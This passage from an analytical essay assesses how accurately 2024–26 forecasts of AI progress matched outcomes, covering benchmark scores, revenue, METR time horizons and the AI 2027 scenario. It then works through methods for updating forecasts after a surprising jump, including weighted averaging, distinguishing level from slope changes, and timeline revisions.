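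The fine-tuning experiment is the best evidence that models can already write well and need only the right elicitation. GPT-4o came out before the first reasoning models, and with an ordinary prompt its writing had the same clichés as other models' writing. After inexpensive training on one author's books, experts preferred its excerpts to those of trained writers. If the model had been learning to write from those books, more books should have helped, but they made no difference. Fine-tuning more likely removed habits from earlier training and gave the model a particular voice to imitate.

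But the author's books also give the model a clear target, which ordinary training lacks. A developer who wants a model to write well for everyone has no equivalent of Han Kang's complete works to train it on. The experiment also covered only texts of up to 450 words. Over a whole book, a writer has to decide what to withhold and when to reveal it, and the leading models of spring 2026 were still poor at leaving a mystery open. METR similarly found that models did badly on tasks that need judgment.

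Whether models already have a writing skill seems to depend on the length and purpose of the text. They seem to have a latent ability to write good sentences and convincing imitations, but planning a long work may be a skill they haven't learned yet and one that is hard to teach without a reliable judge. We could test this by fine-tuning a current model on novels and asking expert readers to compare whole stories instead of excerpts.

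A company's priorities also matter. Altman attributed GPT-5.2's poor prose to limited capacity rather than to the difficulty of checking it. Dubois sees no reason the methods used for coding wouldn't work elsewhere, but points out that the people who build models program with them every day and notice what is wrong. If neglect is the main cause, a company could quickly improve its models' prose by deciding to work on it, and neither pretraining loss nor coding benchmarks would predict the improvement.

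## How forecasts fared and how to update on a jump

Several groups published numerical forecasts of AI progress before the coding agents of late 2025 appeared. Their forecasts were fairly accurate about the overall pace of progress on benchmarks, less accurate about individual benchmarks, and least accurate about how much people would pay for AI.

### How accurate the forecasts were

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The last column follows from the other three:

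| Benchmark | Score at the start | Forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

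On average, forecasters expected 90% of the gain that occurred, but the figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 57% to 127%. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's scores were much higher than the starting scores in two rows.

Respondents who expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suit reasoning models and that developers try hard to raise this score. Epoch AI agrees and finds it puzzling that scores fell short. It doubted that faulty questions had capped the scores, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious flaws in about 16% of it, so faulty questions are now a plausible explanation. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

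The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue even though most of them were early-career AI professionals who expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

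*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, covers more than benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast path from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the overall figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimates that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

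In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall grade to between 70% and 90%, using newer data and dropping some old predictions. It also judged the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government brings the country's AI projects together, was mostly wrong. The group is grading its own work, but readers can check its forecast of coding automation in early 2026, which was within weeks of the programmers' reports.

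The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed forecasters since June 2025. Its members include superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most forecasters were too cautious, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026. Models passed that a year early and scored 94% by September 2026.

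The best forecast of the overall trend came from the paper behind Epoch AI's index. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the published index (11 to 16). Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose at about 14 points a year.

They also gave a formula for converting capability into a 50% time horizon:

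time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability was 2.65 units. Adding thirteen months of growth at 0.55 units a year gives about 3.25 units in September 2026, which corresponds to a time horizon of roughly 28 hours. The interval for the slope gives a range of 19 to 46 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a time horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is only a rough check. Ho and colleagues' longest forecast, a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, is still unresolved.

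This table compares the main forecasts with what happened. The two Opus 4.5 forecasts were reconstructed from growth rates and starting points that were available at the time or soon afterwards.

| Date | Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Median of survey responses | 90% of the actual gain on average, with errors in both directions |
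| Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion in combined revenue | Median of survey responses | $30.4 billion: far too low |
| March 2025 | 144 minutes for Opus 4.5 | METR's seven-month doubling, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 289 minutes: far too low |
| April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | 74.5%: too high |
| April 2025 | Growth of the 80% time horizon | *AI 2027* model and published graph | 1.04 times the model's pace, 0.66 times the graph's |
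| August 2025 | 218 minutes for Opus 4.5 | METR's trend since 2023, from GPT-5 | 289 minutes: too low, until METR revised its tasks |
| After June 2025 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Typical panel forecast | Reached in April 2026: too slow |
| December 2025 | About 13 index points a year | Straight line through record-setting models | About 14 a year to June 2026: close |
| Early 2026 | Tenfold yearly growth in time horizons slows in 2026 or 2027 | Limits on scaling up reasoning training | Still about tenfold in November 2026: unmet so far |

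Benchmark forecasts from winter 2024–25 and *AI 2027* were sometimes too high, but later forecasts that missed were mostly too low. Todd blames his early errors partly on doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

### What forecasters could and could not foresee

The overall trend was predictable about a year ahead. Forecasts for individual benchmarks were less reliable because the results also depended on faulty questions, developers' priorities and which scores they chose to publish.

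Nobody could have reliably forecast the month of a jump. Suppose a trend forecast of a model's time horizon has a standard error of 0.3 in natural logarithms, so it is usually right to within a factor of about 1.35. If the time horizon doubles every 165 days, that error equals 71 days of progress in either direction. The 95% range for when models reach a given level is then about nine months wide, even if the trend is exactly right. *AI 2027* came close on coding automation, but one success doesn't show that its method can date such changes in general.

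Forecasters also couldn't tell which company would lead. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead at zero to two months. With leads that short, a few weeks between releases can change which company is ahead.

New uses were the hardest to predict. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a set of seven famous math problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original mathematics.

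### Updating on Opus 4.5

Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 expected Opus 4.5 to have a time horizon of 218 minutes, as METR's trend implied, and then saw METR's estimate of 289 minutes. The new estimate should lie between the two, closer to the more precise one. Because time horizons grow by multiplication, the calculation uses natural logarithms:

1. The forecast is ln 218, or 5.384. With an assumed uncertainty of 0.3, its weight is 1 / 0.3², or 11.1.
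2. The measurement is ln 289, or 5.666. Its 95% interval, 110 to 1,268 minutes, is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so its uncertainty is (ln 1,268 − ln 110) / 3.92, or about 0.62. Its weight is 1 / 0.62², or 2.6.
3. The weighted average is (11.1 × 5.384 + 2.6 × 5.666) / 13.7, or 5.437. Converting back gives about 230 minutes.

The measurement was a third above the forecast, but the new estimate is only about 5% above it. At the old rate of growth, a 5% increase takes about 13 days, while an increase of a third takes more than two months. The interval for Opus 4.5 extends further above the measurement than below it, so treating it as symmetrical is an approximation.

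A less certain forecaster should move further, and so should one who sees several new models beat the trend. For the rows with more than one model, the table treats each result as evidence of how far the newest models in general are from the trend:

| Evidence | Uncertainty of the forecast | New estimate for Opus 4.5's release date |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 0.3 | 230 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 alone | 0.6 | 250 minutes |
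| Opus 4.5 alone | 1.0 | 267 minutes |
| Four models, each a third above trend, with independent errors | 0.3 | 250 minutes |
| The same four models, with errors that have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.3 | 235 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.3 | 212 minutes |

METR gives every model the same tasks, so the errors in their scores can be correlated. If those tasks are unusually easy for the latest models, four high scores are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

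The last row uses METR's actual results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came in at 173 minutes, against a trend of 214. Its interval is narrower than that of Opus 4.5, so it gets more than twice the weight. Combining the two results puts the leading edge slightly below the trend. A forecaster who updated only on Opus 4.5, the more exciting result, would have moved in the wrong direction.

METR's January revision points the same way. With those figures, the same method gives about 356 minutes for Opus 4.5, below the trend's 381.

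### Telling the three kinds of jump apart

After a surprising result, a forecaster has to decide whether to change the starting level, the growth rate, or only the forecast of how people will use AI.

| Pattern | Evidence for it | How long to wait | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | Later models stay above the old trend by a constant factor; a one-time cause, such as a large backlog of chips | Until at least two or three further releases | The starting level |
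| Slope change | The gap grows with each release, at several companies and on different kinds of test; the cause is still operating | Usually several months | The rate of growth, in steps as evidence accumulates |
| Threshold crossing | Scores stay on trend while use of AI or acceptance of its work rises sharply | Weeks, with good usage data | The forecast of use, not of ability |

For the difference between a level shift and a slope change, a rough formula gives the waiting time:

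days = 2 × uncertainty / (ln 2 × (1 / new doubling time − 1 / old doubling time))

The factor of 2 means waiting until the gap between the two forecasts is twice the measurement error. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every 131 days and might now be doubling every 89. METR's revised interval for Opus 4.5 corresponds to an uncertainty of about 0.37, so measuring a single later model could distinguish the two rates after about 296 days. Measuring four later models with independent errors would halve the uncertainty and cut the wait to about 148 days.

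A change in pace can be detected sooner on Epoch AI's index because its scores are more precise relative to the trend. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, forecasts based on the old and new pace would differ by twice the typical error in a model's score after a little over two months. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' simulations, but those also produced many false alarms, so a forecaster should look for the same change on another measure before accepting it.

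Detecting a threshold crossing requires other data, and even revenue can mislead. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose fivefold in five months, from over $500 million by early September 2025, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, to over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Usage had already grown more than tenfold in the three months before September. Although usage and revenue are different measures, demand was clearly rising fast before Opus 4.5, so the revenue growth alone doesn't establish a jump in November. Weekly figures for the same group of customers would be much better evidence of a crossing.

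Forecasters can tell from some failures that models are approaching a threshold, as when METR's maintainers rejected code only for its quality. When such near misses become common, forecasters should expect a modest gain in ability to have a large effect on use.

### When to mix trends and when to use computing power

When two trends fit past data but lead to different forecasts, giving weight to both is safer. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months and a less certain one of three months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the slow trend gives 144 minutes for Opus 4.5 and the fast one gives 472. Their geometric mean is 261 minutes, 10% below METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5.

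The weights should change with each new result. Someone who started at 50% for each trend should multiply each weight by the probability of the new result under that trend, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%. With the same uncertainties as before, Opus 4.5 raises the fast trend's weight only from 50% to 56%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, raises it to about 89%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the two measurements share some errors, but it shows that a second high result can quickly make one trend much more likely than the other.

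A forecast that mixes two trends does worse than the better trend alone. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one turned out to be right. He also misjudged low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

Computing power is more useful for long forecasts than for short ones. *AI 2027*'s predictions of growth in computing power were mostly on pace in 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo say that most of their uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of compute produces. They also estimate that no training run in 2025 was substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released that February. Someone who looked only at the size of the largest training run would have expected little progress for the rest of the year.

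For the next six months, a forecaster will therefore usually do better by extrapolating from measured results. Over several years, inputs matter more, because a trend that depends on spending growing tenfold each year must end when the money or the chips run out. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend.

### Steady growth, saturation or acceleration

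In early 2026, people had good reason to expect saturation because scaling up reasoning training was becoming more expensive. One forecaster calculated that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on METR's original trend, and expected the old pace to return by the end of 2026 or in 2027. In November 2026, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but anyone who relied on it in 2026 would have underestimated that year's growth.

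The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times as the evidence changed. For most of 2026, its main milestone was an automated coder, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, it switched to a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

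| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner than in April | Two new methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

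In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 contributed to Kokotajlo's change, and it impressed him so much that he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

The August update added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

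Anthropic's staff had reported a higher uplift, about 4, which implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These numbers bring the date forward to about June 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks employees probably exaggerate their gains. Still, two reasonable sets of inputs give dates nearly a year apart, which shows how uncertain the method is, even though all three methods gave similar dates.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. In response, all the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down.

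They reached this conclusion in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of their forecasting model that matched the 1.7 figure.

That last method treats a very uncertain number as exact. If perhaps 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI, the result is roughly 1.7. METR's lower ratio of 1.4, for models from all developers, would give only about 1.3. As in the Opus 4.5 example, a forecaster should move only part of the way towards 1.7. A large revision may still be right, because a result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence that the model was wrong.

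Some others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress may be close, while many people remain sceptical. In February, before METR's report, a simpler model listed in METR's research notes predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

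The three views imply very different time horizons for 2027. This table starts from 40 hours in September 2026:

| Assumption | March 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to doubling every 7 months | 72 hours | 131 hours |
| Growth continues at one doubling every 3.6 months | 127 hours | 403 hours |
| The pace doubles, to one doubling every 1.8 months | 403 hours | about 4,000 hours |

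If METR's measurements remain as uncertain as its first one for Opus 4.5, a single result in March could not reliably distinguish saturation from steady growth. By September, the two would differ by about a factor of three, and results from a few models could tell them apart. Acceleration would produce a larger gap sooner, but testing for it would require tasks that take a person hundreds or thousands of hours. Kinniment and colleagues already describe AI's abilities as "getting harder to measure".
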